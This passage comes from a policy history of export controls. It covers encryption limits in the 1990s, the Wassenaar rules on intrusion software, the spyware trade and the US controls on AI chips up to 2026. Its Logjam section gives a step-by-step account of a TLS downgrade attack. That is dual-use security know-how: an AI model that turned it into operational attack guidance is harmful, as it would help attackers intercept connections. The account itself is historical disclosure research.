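An attacker who tries every possible key finds the right one, on average, halfway through the search. The National Research Council assumed that computers of a given price doubled in speed every 18 months. At that rate, it would take 24 years before a computer of the same price could search for a 56-bit DES key as quickly as its predecessor could search for a 40-bit key. An attacker can avoid most of that wait by using more machines or chips built for the purpose.

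Between 1995 and 1998, students and volunteers showed how much this mattered through brute-force searches for cryptographic keys, usually in answer to public challenges. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* gives details of most of these searches, and the National Research Council described two of the earliest.

| Date | Key | Who searched, and with what | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
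| July 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | Damien Doligez in France, about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | About 200 volunteers | 32 hours |
| January 1996 | 40-bit RC4 | An MIT undergraduate, one $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, mainly workstations on campus | 3.5 hours |
| February 1997 | 48-bit RC5 | Germano Caronni and others, thousands of computers over the internet | 13 days |
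| June 1997 | 56-bit DES | The volunteer project DESCHALL, up to 14,000 machines in a day | about 90 days |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | The volunteer network distributed.net | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | A machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group | 56 hours |

Goldberg, who announced his result in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (1997), found a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours after trying about a third of the possibilities. Trying all of them at his speed would have taken 11 hours. Searching the same fraction of 56-bit keys on the same machines would have taken 65,536 times as long, or 26 years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine, which tested 89 billion keys a second, could have tried every 56-bit key in a little over nine days and every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

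In 1996 the National Research Council recommended making DES easy to export. It judged that DES would likely be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organisations could afford to attack it. But volunteers broke a DES key in 1997, and in July 1998 a non-profit group broke one in less than three days. That September the government relaxed its rules on exporting 56-bit products. By then, according to Diffie and Landau, customers around the world wanted 128 bits.

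### Strong encryption outside the United States

People abroad could get stronger encryption before the limit rose. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program that used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. In 1991 another person posted it to an internet discussion group, and people abroad could copy it at once. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan back into a computer file, and the government did not object. The export controls added almost no delay for foreigners who had heard of PGP and were willing to learn it.

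The treatment of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* shows how little time a control could gain by then. The State Department let people export the book, which included pages of source code, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the code themselves. Retyping it would delay a competent programmer by days, though the National Research Council pointed out that it also gives an adversary another chance to make mistakes, and that controls work by putting up several such obstacles.

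The dispute then turned to whether foreigners could buy comparable products from foreign companies. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. The United Kingdom made 139 of them and Germany 104, followed by Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES, such as the Swiss-designed IDEA, which has a 128-bit key. Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign and American products were on average of comparable quality. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the study.

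A count of products does not measure their quality. The compilers of an earlier version of the same survey had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it listed. The National Research Council committee examined manuals and brochures for foreign products in that version and found serious flaws in some products. One British product accepted a single-character password as a key, and an Israeli one let the user set the minimum key length to zero. But the committee saw no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

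A more serious objection is that almost all the foreign products were separate security tools. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from any foreign manufacturer. People used American word processors, browsers and operating systems, and few would install a second program just to encrypt their work.

Foreign suppliers also worked under looser rules in some respects. Digital Data Security Limited, a company that sells encryption software, says that CoCom's members had agreed to exempt mass-market and public-domain software from control. The United States still applied stricter rules to encryption. Other major producing countries did control exports to some extent, according to the Commerce Department and the NSA.

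*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 count and found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. The foreign total was lower than in 1999, but this is weak evidence that the supply shrank, because the 1999 list had been accumulating entries since 1993. Schneier and colleagues found very few of the earlier products still on the market. Foreign suppliers were also spread across 54 countries, up from 35 in 1999, which made it even harder for any one government to control the supply.

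### Bernstein and code as speech

In February 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court. He had developed an encryption algorithm and wanted to publish it, post a program that used it and discuss both at public meetings. Under the export rules he risked prosecution if he did any of this without a licence. He argued that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution almost always forbids.

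In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss Bernstein's case and ruled that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. Bernstein won in the district court, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with him. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government rewrote its export rules and asked the court to declare the case moot, which it did. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government may license the publication of code, a question that controls on model weights raise again.

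Other courts were less sympathetic. In March 1996 a judge in Washington dismissed a suit by Philip Karn, the engineer who had asked to export the *Applied Cryptography* disk. The Ninth Circuit itself had upheld the munitions rules on technical information in 1978, provided officials applied them only to information significantly and directly related to items on the munitions list. Bernstein's case probably mattered more as a threat to the controls than as a legal precedent. Diffie and Landau think the government feared that the Supreme Court would strike down its controls on encryption source code.

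### The liberalisation of 2000

The government tried several compromises before it gave way. In 1993 it introduced Clipper, an 80-bit system that let federal agencies recover the keys, but few people adopted it. At the end of 1996 it transferred most encryption exports to the Commerce Department. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key-recovery systems, which would let the authorities obtain a user's key.

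In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would drop most of the limits, and the new rules appeared on 14 January 2000. Diffie and Landau note in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the rules set no limit on the strength of retail products. A company had to submit a retail product for a single review, and could ship it after thirty days if it heard nothing. Anyone who posted open-source code on the internet had only to notify the government. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining controls as review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and what it called nations of concern. In July 2000 the government also dropped the licence requirement for exports to the European Union and several other countries.

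Diffie and Landau attribute the change to several pressures. The internet had created a commercial need for encryption, and open-source software had no single manufacturer for officials to regulate. Five congressional committees had passed a bill to loosen the controls. European governments were freeing their own encryption exports, alarmed by reports that an American interception network was collecting commercial communications. The armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security, which companies had little reason to make if they couldn't sell it abroad. After the attacks of September 2001, a senator proposed new controls on encryption but found no support and dropped the idea within weeks.

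### The two delays

The controls affected knowledge and products differently. Knowledge of strong algorithms spread almost without delay. DES was a public standard from 1977, researchers published freely, and by 1999 companies in dozens of countries sold products based on the results. The controls did not delay the major powers, which did not need foreign products because they tended to use encryption of their own design, as the National Research Council noted.

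The controls appear to have delayed strong encryption as an ordinary feature of popular software. American companies made about half their sales abroad, and producing, supporting and explaining two versions of a program cost more than one, so many gave everyone the weaker version. Netscape sold a boxed browser in the American market with keys of up to 128 bits and offered a downloadable version with 40-bit keys. Most Americans downloaded the browser and so got the weaker encryption. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace with a stronger one, though the committee expected that many would not. The FBI, which supported the controls, told the committee that they had quite possibly held back the spread and sales of encryption products within the United States.

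The length of the delay is uncertain. Netscape was already taking encrypted orders over the web in the summer of 1995, and the general limit on retail products ended in January 2000. If companies would otherwise have shipped 128-bit keys from the start, the controls delayed strong encryption in browsers by about four and a half years. The 1997 exception shortened the delay to perhaps two years for banks and their customers. The delay was shorter still for any company that would have taken time to see a demand for strong encryption.

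The National Research Council attributed part of the slow uptake to lack of demand, since few Americans used encryption either, though no law stopped them. But the controls also affected the American market, as the Netscape example shows, so the comparison with Americans probably understates their effect. Nobody appears to have measured the delay for ordinary users, but these dates suggest that two to five years is a reasonable range.

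Customers with a pressing need could sometimes get strong encryption sooner. American controls helped create the German company Brokat, which then made the controls less effective by selling German banks stronger encryption than the banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Brokat barely existed in 1994, but by 1998 it had half the European internet banking market, according to an American advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote.

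### The case that signals intelligence gained

The policy made sense given its aims. The National Research Council lists delaying strong encryption as a main purpose of the controls. It reports that senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread and reduce what they could collect, but wanted to postpone this.

Diffie and Landau explain why delaying encryption in ordinary products could help the NSA more than delaying the spread of knowledge about it. An interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message. If few people encrypt, the system can search most messages for something of interest and record the encrypted ones because they stand out. If many people encrypt, even weakly, the system can't tell which messages matter, and storing them all would overwhelm it. The NSA therefore had less reason to worry about a few determined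 users of PGP than about a browser or email program that encrypted everything by default. The National Research Council interpreted the Zimmermann investigation similarly, reasoning that two copies of a good program abroad threatened nobody but 20 million might.

A 40-bit key was too weak to protect an individual message from a determined student, yet Diffie and Landau think 40-bit encryption on even a few percent of the world's traffic would have been a formidable barrier to mass interception. If they are right, the 40-bit key was an odd compromise. Most of the benefit to the NSA would have come from companies that left encryption out altogether, because licensing was slow and unpredictable, and from the review process, which gave the government detailed technical information about American products.

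Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, conclude that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. The National Research Council committee, in which 13 of the 16 members had security clearances, thought the controls had "a nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide. It recommended relaxing them gradually, partly to give the intelligence agencies time to adjust. Nobody outside those agencies can say what they learned in the extra years, or whether they used the time to adjust. It is also unclear how much of the intelligence came from dangerous targets, who had the most reason to find stronger encryption elsewhere.

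### What ordinary users lost

Encryption is mainly a defensive tool, so any delay in its spread left the people who needed protection without it for longer. A multinational company told the National Research Council that intruders had broken into its customer support office in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the office belonged to a Chinese company, so the exception for American-controlled firms did not easily cover it. The rules also exempted tools that check the identity of people logging in to a network, but Kerberos, one such program, contained a small amount of code for secrecy as well. Most sites that distributed it therefore removed all the encryption code, and fewer people used it.

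The commercial cost is harder to establish. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its lowest figure was a few hundred million dollars a year, and it noted that companies and officials disagreed about what counted as a lost sale.

Some of the damage from the controls appeared only after they ended. The web's security protocol, now called Transport Layer Security (TLS), had included weak "export" options so that browsers and servers could comply with the limits. Nobody needed these options after 2000, but many servers still accepted them, and in 2015 researchers found two ways to use them against modern browsers.

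The first attack, FREAK, relied on programming mistakes that let an attacker trick a browser into using a 512-bit RSA key, the export limit of 1992. RSA is a public-key system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Clayton records that the first public factoring of a 512-bit number took 5.2 months on 292 machines, after 2.2 months of preparation. By 2015, factoring a number of that length was much faster.

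The second attack, Logjam, used a flaw in the protocol itself. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper that disclosed it, concerns Diffie-Hellman, another method for agreeing on a secret key. The attacker sits between the browser and the server, for instance on a shared network, and proceeds as follows:

1. The browser offers the server a list of strong encryption options. The attacker replaces the list with a request for export-grade Diffie-Hellman.
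2. The server replies with 512-bit values and signs them. The signature does not cover the choice of option, so the browser takes the reply for an ordinary strong one.
3. The attacker works out the secret from the 512-bit values and derives the session keys.
4. Browser and server finish by checking that they saw the same conversation. The attacker, who now has the keys, forges this check and can read or alter everything that follows.

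The third step was practical because most servers used the same few published numbers. The researchers spent a week on calculations for one of these 512-bit numbers and could then break an individual connection in about a minute. *Imperfect forward secrecy* reports that 82% of the vulnerable servers used a single number, and that the attack worked against 8.4% of the million most popular websites that offered secure connections. Browser makers responded by rejecting such short keys.

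The researchers counted sites open to attack, not victims, so the harm to users is unknown. The controls were only one cause. The designers of TLS made the signature mistake, and server operators left the old options on for fifteen years. But without the export rules, the designers would have had little reason to include a 512-bit option, and an attacker who can only force a browser to use a weaker setting needs one weak enough to break. American websites and users were as exposed as foreign ones.

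## The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software since 2013

In December 2013 the Wassenaar governments agreed to control tools made for breaking into computers, whereas the American encryption rules had restricted a tool that people mainly use to protect themselves. Their main concern was spyware, which secretly copies data from a phone or computer and sometimes takes control of it. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists reported that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments accused of serious human rights violations.

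The governments made this agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which they set up in 1996, two years after CoCom closed. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how it works. Its 42 participating states keep common lists of military and dual-use items and can change them only by consensus. Russia and Ukraine both take part, and agreement on new entries has become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

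The arrangement is voluntary. Each state writes the lists into its own law and decides alone whether to grant a licence. A single CoCom member could block an exception for an embargoed item, but Wassenaar states only tell one another about certain licences they have refused. Israel and China are outside the arrangement. Israel, which has the most known spyware makers, still copies the dual-use list into its own law, as do at least 21 other outside states, but China does not.

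### What the December 2013 entries cover

The entries began as French and British proposals, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update*. They depend on the term "intrusion software", defined as software that avoids detection by security tools or defeats a device's protections. The software must also either extract or alter data, or make a program on the device carry out instructions from outside. The definition therefore covers spyware and many exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw.

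The entries control systems, equipment and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A spyware vendor's customer typically receives a program that prepares a copy of the spyware for each target, a way of getting it onto the target's phone, and a server that sends commands and collects the stolen data. The vendor needs a licence to export all three, but the copy on the target's phone is not controlled.

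The rules do not control intrusion software itself, for practical reasons. Each copy is different, which makes it hard to describe on a list. Controlling it would also have made every infected laptop a potential export violation whenever its owner crossed a border. The definition of intrusion software also excludes common engineering tools such as debuggers, which programmers use to examine a running program.

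Access Now, a digital rights group, wrote in 2015 that people misunderstood the entries partly because the definition of intrusion software is separate from the list of controlled items. Many readers wrongly assumed that every exploit needed a licence. But the technology entry raised a real problem, because a researcher who explains in detail how to exploit a flaw may be passing on know-how for developing intrusion software.

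### The dispute over security research

The European Union added the entries to its own control list at the end of 2014, and member states began issuing licences under them in 2015. The United States published a draft rule and asked for comments.

BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The draft explicitly covered products for penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own network to find weak points. It also covered unpublished research on software flaws. Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything with a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. BIS could ask applicants for the relevant source code.

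Under these rules, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to explain it to that company. Sharing the details with a foreign colleague in the same office could have been a deemed export. But American export rules do not apply to published information, so the researcher could have posted everything online without a licence, even though criminals would also see it.

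BIS received almost 300 comments. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections under three headings: the entries covered more than their drafters had intended, they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple security research. Most of the objections were predictions about a draft that never took effect, and many came from companies with a commercial interest in loose rules. Japan's version of the rules did cause some disruption. In 2015, legal doubts about it led HP to withdraw from a Tokyo hacking contest where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

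Few researchers in the EU seem to have applied for licences. Authorities there granted between 7 and 25 a year for intrusion items from 2015 to 2021, far fewer than the number of times security companies must have exchanged technical details. Researchers may have concluded that the rules did not cover them, ignored the rules, or avoided sharing their work across borders. Only the last would be a chilling effect, and the licence counts don't show whether it happened.

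The United States decided not to revise its draft and asked the other Wassenaar states to renegotiate. In December 2017 they made three main changes:

- The entries on systems and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, which is narrower than operating or communicating with it.
- The entries on technology exclude know-how that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
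- The entry on software excludes products that only deliver ordinary updates with the device owner's permission.

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The exemption therefore depends on who receives the information. A researcher may explain a flaw to the manufacturer without a licence, but can't rely on the exemption when selling the same explanation to a broker who supplies spyware companies. Bromley and Maletta note that the 2017 text does not explicitly exempt penetration-testing tools, and that some governments appear to control the more advanced ones.

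### The American rule of 2021

BIS published its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. The rule added the entries to the American control list and created a broad licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies export without applying for a licence in most cases.

| Buyer of an intrusion item | Does the exporter need to apply for a licence? |
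|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country, such as Iran or North Korea | Yes |
| A government body in a country on American lists of security, weapons proliferation or arms embargo concerns | Yes, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private buyer in a country of national security or arms embargo concern | Yes, except for vulnerability disclosure, incident response, and sales to banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies |
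| Most other buyers | No |

The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the item on a computer system without its owner's or operator's permission. Penetration testers can use the exception because they work with that permission, but spyware vendors cannot because their customers almost always act without it.

BIS finalised the rule in May 2022, changing how it treats government buyers in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for "Cybersecurity Items"* (2022) summarises the changes. The Code of Federal Regulations still included the exception, *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, in August 2026.

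BIS expected the control to add only about 170 licence applications a year, 120 for items in categories already on the control list and 50 for the new intrusion entries. It expected about 1,010 shipments of the new items to qualify for the exception. The long delay before the rule took effect mattered less than it might seem, because BIS already controlled many of these products for their encryption.

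### Licences granted and refused in Europe

The EU publishes more about its licensing of surveillance tools than most governments do. Bromley and Maletta compiled the following figures from European Commission reports.

| Year | Licences for intrusion items | Refusals for all surveillance items |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | no figure |
| 2016 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 13 | no figure |
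| 2019 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 (applications) | 37 |

In 2017, the only year with a breakdown, 13 of the 34 refusals were for intrusion items, while 16 licences for such items were granted. CoCom rejected under 3 per cent of requests in 1977, so European officials appear to have been much stricter with spyware than CoCom was with computers. But nobody outside the licensing offices knows which products or customers the 13 refusals concerned, and some may have involved penetration-testing tools. Only 14 member states supplied data for 2022.

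The list also does not cover products that fall below its technical thresholds. At least 15 EU companies sell digital forensics tools, which extract data from a seized phone or computer, but the EU recorded only two licence applications for these tools in 2021 and 2022. In a 2021 regulation, the EU tried to close such gaps with a catch-all rule for unlisted surveillance tools that may be used for repression or serious human rights violations. When Bromley and Maletta wrote, they had found no reports of authorities or exporters using the rule.

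Some governments also licensed controversial sales. The Greek government admitted that it had approved the export of Intellexa's Predator spyware to Madagascar. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that members of the European Parliament accused Cyprus, Greece and Bulgaria of routinely flouting EU restrictions on spyware exports. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) found exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. The European Commission replied that it "attaches great importance" to surveillance tools as an issue, according to The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026).

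### Vendors that moved, closed or changed their names

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware called Remote Control System. In 2014 Human Rights Watch documented the Ethiopian government's use of it against opposition members and journalists abroad. Italy gave the company a general licence covering many countries, then revoked it in 2016, after hackers had published the company's internal emails. From then on the company had to apply for permission for each sale outside the EU. It still operates, now as Memento Labs. Customers had also been able to buy through resellers. One of these, the Italian company RCS Lab, sold Hacking Team's products to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan from as early as 2012.

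FinFisher, a German company, made a competing product called FinSpy. According to Bromley and Maletta, after Wassenaar adopted the controls, FinFisher reportedly moved its work in this field to offices in states outside the arrangement. German prosecutors still searched its offices in 2020, and it became insolvent and closed in 2022. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without the necessary licence. They said the company had agreed the sale in 2015. If they are right, the licence rule did not stop Turkey's intelligence service from getting the spyware.

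NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, sells under licences from Israel's defence ministry. In November 2021, after the press had revealed that governments were using Pegasus against journalists and politicians, Israeli newspapers reported that the ministry had cut the number of countries eligible to buy cyber tools from 102 to 37. This may be the largest supply restriction in the history of the spyware trade, and Israel is not a member of Wassenaar. The governments that lost eligibility could still seek other suppliers, though their products might be worse.

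Resellers helped some buyers get around trade restrictions. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study of middlemen for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes several cases. In 2017 the Israeli vendor QuaDream set up its own reseller, InReach, to sell its products outside Israel and bypass EU export rules. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it bought Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought more from an Intellexa reseller, which sold through a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. In Mexico, NSO's resellers wrote vague contracts that concealed both the product and its maker.

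Roberts and colleagues rely partly on anonymous interviews, and much of what anyone knows about this trade comes from leaks and court cases. This evidence is biased toward the controls' failures. A sale that escapes the rules may become a scandal, but the public rarely hears about a sale that a vendor abandons because it expects a refusal. Other companies in the same field stayed and tried to comply, and a European maker of network surveillance systems said that being controlled could bring more political and economic support from its government.

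### Counting vendors and buyers

There are several recent counts of the spyware market, but they measure different things.

| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bromley and Maletta | Companies making spyware in August 2025 | 43 in 18 states |
| Graham and colleagues | Vendors and their suppliers, investors, partners, owners and key staff, 1992 to 2024 | 561 in 46 countries |
| Carnegie Endowment | Governments that contracted for commercial spyware or digital forensics tools, 2011 to 2023 | At least 74 |

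Bromley and Maletta included a company only if its own material or two independent sources described the product. They assigned each company to the country where it mainly produces, leaving out sales offices and subsidiaries. They warn that there are more sources on Europe and North America than on China and Russia, where they found only three spyware makers in total.

*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), an earlier report in the Atlantic Council series, draws on company registries, press reports, court records and leaks. Its total includes individuals and investors as well as vendors. Of the 130 entries added to the previous edition, 55 were individuals, 34 were investors and only 4 were vendors. The rise in the total from 435 to 561 overstates the market's growth, because some of the added entries were old companies that the researchers had only just discovered. They found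 43 entities that had started in 2024. They assumed that a company was still active if they found no sign that it had closed.

Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted 74 governments that had bought spyware or forensics tools. The count includes governments that bought only forensics tools, which police use on phones they already hold, so fewer than 74 may have bought spyware. It may also be too low, because governments often keep such contracts secret. There is no reliable figure for the market's value. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* warns that the often-quoted estimate of $12 billion has no rigorous source.

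In Bromley and Maletta's data, the rules also formally cover most of the known industry. Of the 43 spyware makers, 25 are in Wassenaar states and 16, including 11 in Israel, are in other states that copy the list into national law. The remaining two are in China, which does neither. A government that lost one supplier therefore usually had to find another that was subject to much the same list. It could still buy because officials elsewhere approved the sale, did not know about it or failed to enforce the rules. Wassenaar left licensing and enforcement to each state, and this was a bigger problem than foreign availability in the strict sense, meaning supply from countries without the controls.

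Some activities may fall outside the rules. Bromley and Maletta describe a continuing debate about how export controls apply when a vendor keeps its software on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet. It is also less clear whether the controls cover hackers for hire, who break into accounts for a client and may never send a controlled item across a border.

### The Entity List and sanctions

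A licensing rule depends on the vendor's own government to refuse a sale. The United States has other tools it can use if that government approves the sale. One is the BIS Entity List, and anyone sending American goods, software or technology to the foreign companies and people on it needs a licence. BIS added NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, in November 2021, along with a Russian and a Singaporean company. In July 2023 it added Intellexa and related companies in Greece, Ireland, North Macedonia and Hungary.

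The Treasury went further in 2024 by sanctioning people and companies connected with Intellexa. The United States also restricted its own agencies' purchases of commercial spyware and refused visas to people involved in its misuse. Together these measures can limit a vendor's access to equipment and money, its people's travel, and its sales in the largest government market, wherever it does business.

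Bromley and Maletta report that observers widely credit the American measures with a significant effect on the companies they targeted. In 2022 Bloomberg described NSO as taking drastic measures to survive. NSO tried to get off the Entity List, and in May 2025 the American government reportedly refused. A listing can take effect much faster than a criminal prosecution, but it hurts the vendor without taking spyware away from customers who already have it.

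American investors continued to fund the spyware industry. Graham and colleagues counted 31 of them, 20 of them new in 2024, and by their count the United States had become the largest source of investors. In early 2025 the American company Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, which had been on the Entity List for more than three years. The list restricts exports to a company but does not by itself prohibit investment in it.

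### How much delay the rules caused

These studies count companies, licences and customers. None is designed to measure how long a refusal delayed a buyer, so any figure for that delay is an inference.

If Italy refuses a licence to the preferred vendor of a government that has money but few skilled hackers of its own, that government can approach another of the roughly 40 known makers, go through a reseller or hire hackers. Each option requires negotiation, installation and training, which might take several months. A reasonable estimate of the added delay is therefore zero to about one year. The lower end applies if the buyer was already talking to several vendors or if the original vendor sells through another country.

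The range does not apply to every buyer. Large states make some of their own tools, so licensing rules probably delay their intelligence agencies very little. A small government that most exporting countries refuse to supply could wait much longer. The EU bans or restricts exports of surveillance equipment to countries including Iran, Syria, Myanmar and Belarus, but the published data do not show how long any of them went without spyware. Spyware vendors sell mainly to governments, and the rules do little to stop criminal groups from writing their own tools or buying them on illegal markets.

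The market counts do not show how many buyers there would have been without the controls. At least 74 governments bought spyware or forensics tools, so most of the world's governments are not known to have done so. Licensing may explain some of that, but so may cost, lack of interest and secrecy.

### Transparency and legal leverage

Delay may be the wrong measure for these rules. Bromley and Maletta judge that export controls and sanctions have produced significant results against the spread and misuse of spyware, and they emphasise oversight, transparency and restraint. A company applying for a licence must tell its government what it is selling, to whom and for what purpose. Officials can then attach conditions to the product's use and share information with other governments. Wassenaar also gave governments a common technical definition of intrusion software, which the EU and the United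 States wrote into law. Selling without a licence is an offence that prosecutors can prove without showing what the customer did with the spyware. This gave the Munich prosecutors a basis for charging FinFisher's managers.

The public sees much less of this information than officials do. Wassenaar does not require states to publish their licensing decisions, and Bromley and Maletta name Britain and Switzerland as exceptions that publish detailed data on dual-use exports. The 2021 EU regulation requires an annual public report on surveillance exports, but in January 2024 the European Commission advised member states to list technology types separately from destinations. A reader can learn that the EU licensed spyware and that it licensed exports to a certain country, but often not whether the spyware went there. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies exported these items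 that more detail could identify the companies.

Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to all 27 EU member states but could fill only a fraction of the gaps, because many authorities gave incomplete answers or cited trade secrets and national security. The Commission was due to begin a formal evaluation of the regulation by September 2026. Human Rights Watch has asked it to publish the buyer, the product and the decision for each application.

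## Controls on AI chips since 2022

Licensing rules do little to delay a large state that can write its own hacking tools. Controls on AI models have the same weakness, because Chinese developers can still train a cyber-capable model if the United States stops selling one to China. American controls on chips, which began in October 2022, are meant to slow that training. They have broader aims than limiting hacking, but the Commerce Department lists cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption" among its reasons for the newest rule.

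### Why developers need chips

Developers train and run models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. A developer short of GPUs may have to train a smaller model, take longer to train it, or run fewer of the experiments that show how to build the next one. Nobody can copy a chip like a program, and few companies can make the best ones. In that respect AI chips resemble the supercomputers that CoCom embargoed. But officials had only a few supercomputer sales a year to watch, whereas Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells millions of GPUs.

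### The rules up to January 2026

The Biden administration announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. They blocked Nvidia and its American rival AMD from selling their high-end AI chips in China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The government also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, because China would not need Nvidia's chips if it could make equivalents.

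Nvidia responded with products that fell just within the limits. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* reports that the H800, a slightly modified version of Nvidia's H100, was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the weaker H20. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that a December 2024 update added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List and gave exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted similar controls.

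In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that would also have covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and later loosened the controls on China. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* reports that the Chinese government had by then barred the H20 and told companies to prefer Huawei's chips, and that some experts saw the ban as a bargaining tactic. The United States then agreed to license the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, and BIS published the conditions on 13 January 2026.

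One condition on H200 exports capped sales to China at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the cap allowed about 890,000 chips. It predicts that the chips would give Chinese developers a serious boost and argues that officials had no feasible way to keep them from military users.

### The November 2026 rule

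Chinese companies could still rent chips they could not buy. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, got access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties. This was usually legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS had held since January 2009 that selling computing power over the internet is not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing that could not import them.

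Congress had tried to close this gap. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, and the House has since passed a revised version. BIS acted first, with an interim final rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

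The main provision of the Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that supplies a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The licence requirement still applies to the chips and not to the rental of computing power.

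"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the threshold applies to the total across data centres linked to share work over a network. This addresses a weakness in the computer controls of the 1990s, which buyers could get around by linking many uncontrolled machines. An operator also needs a licence if it bought the chips for permitted customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.

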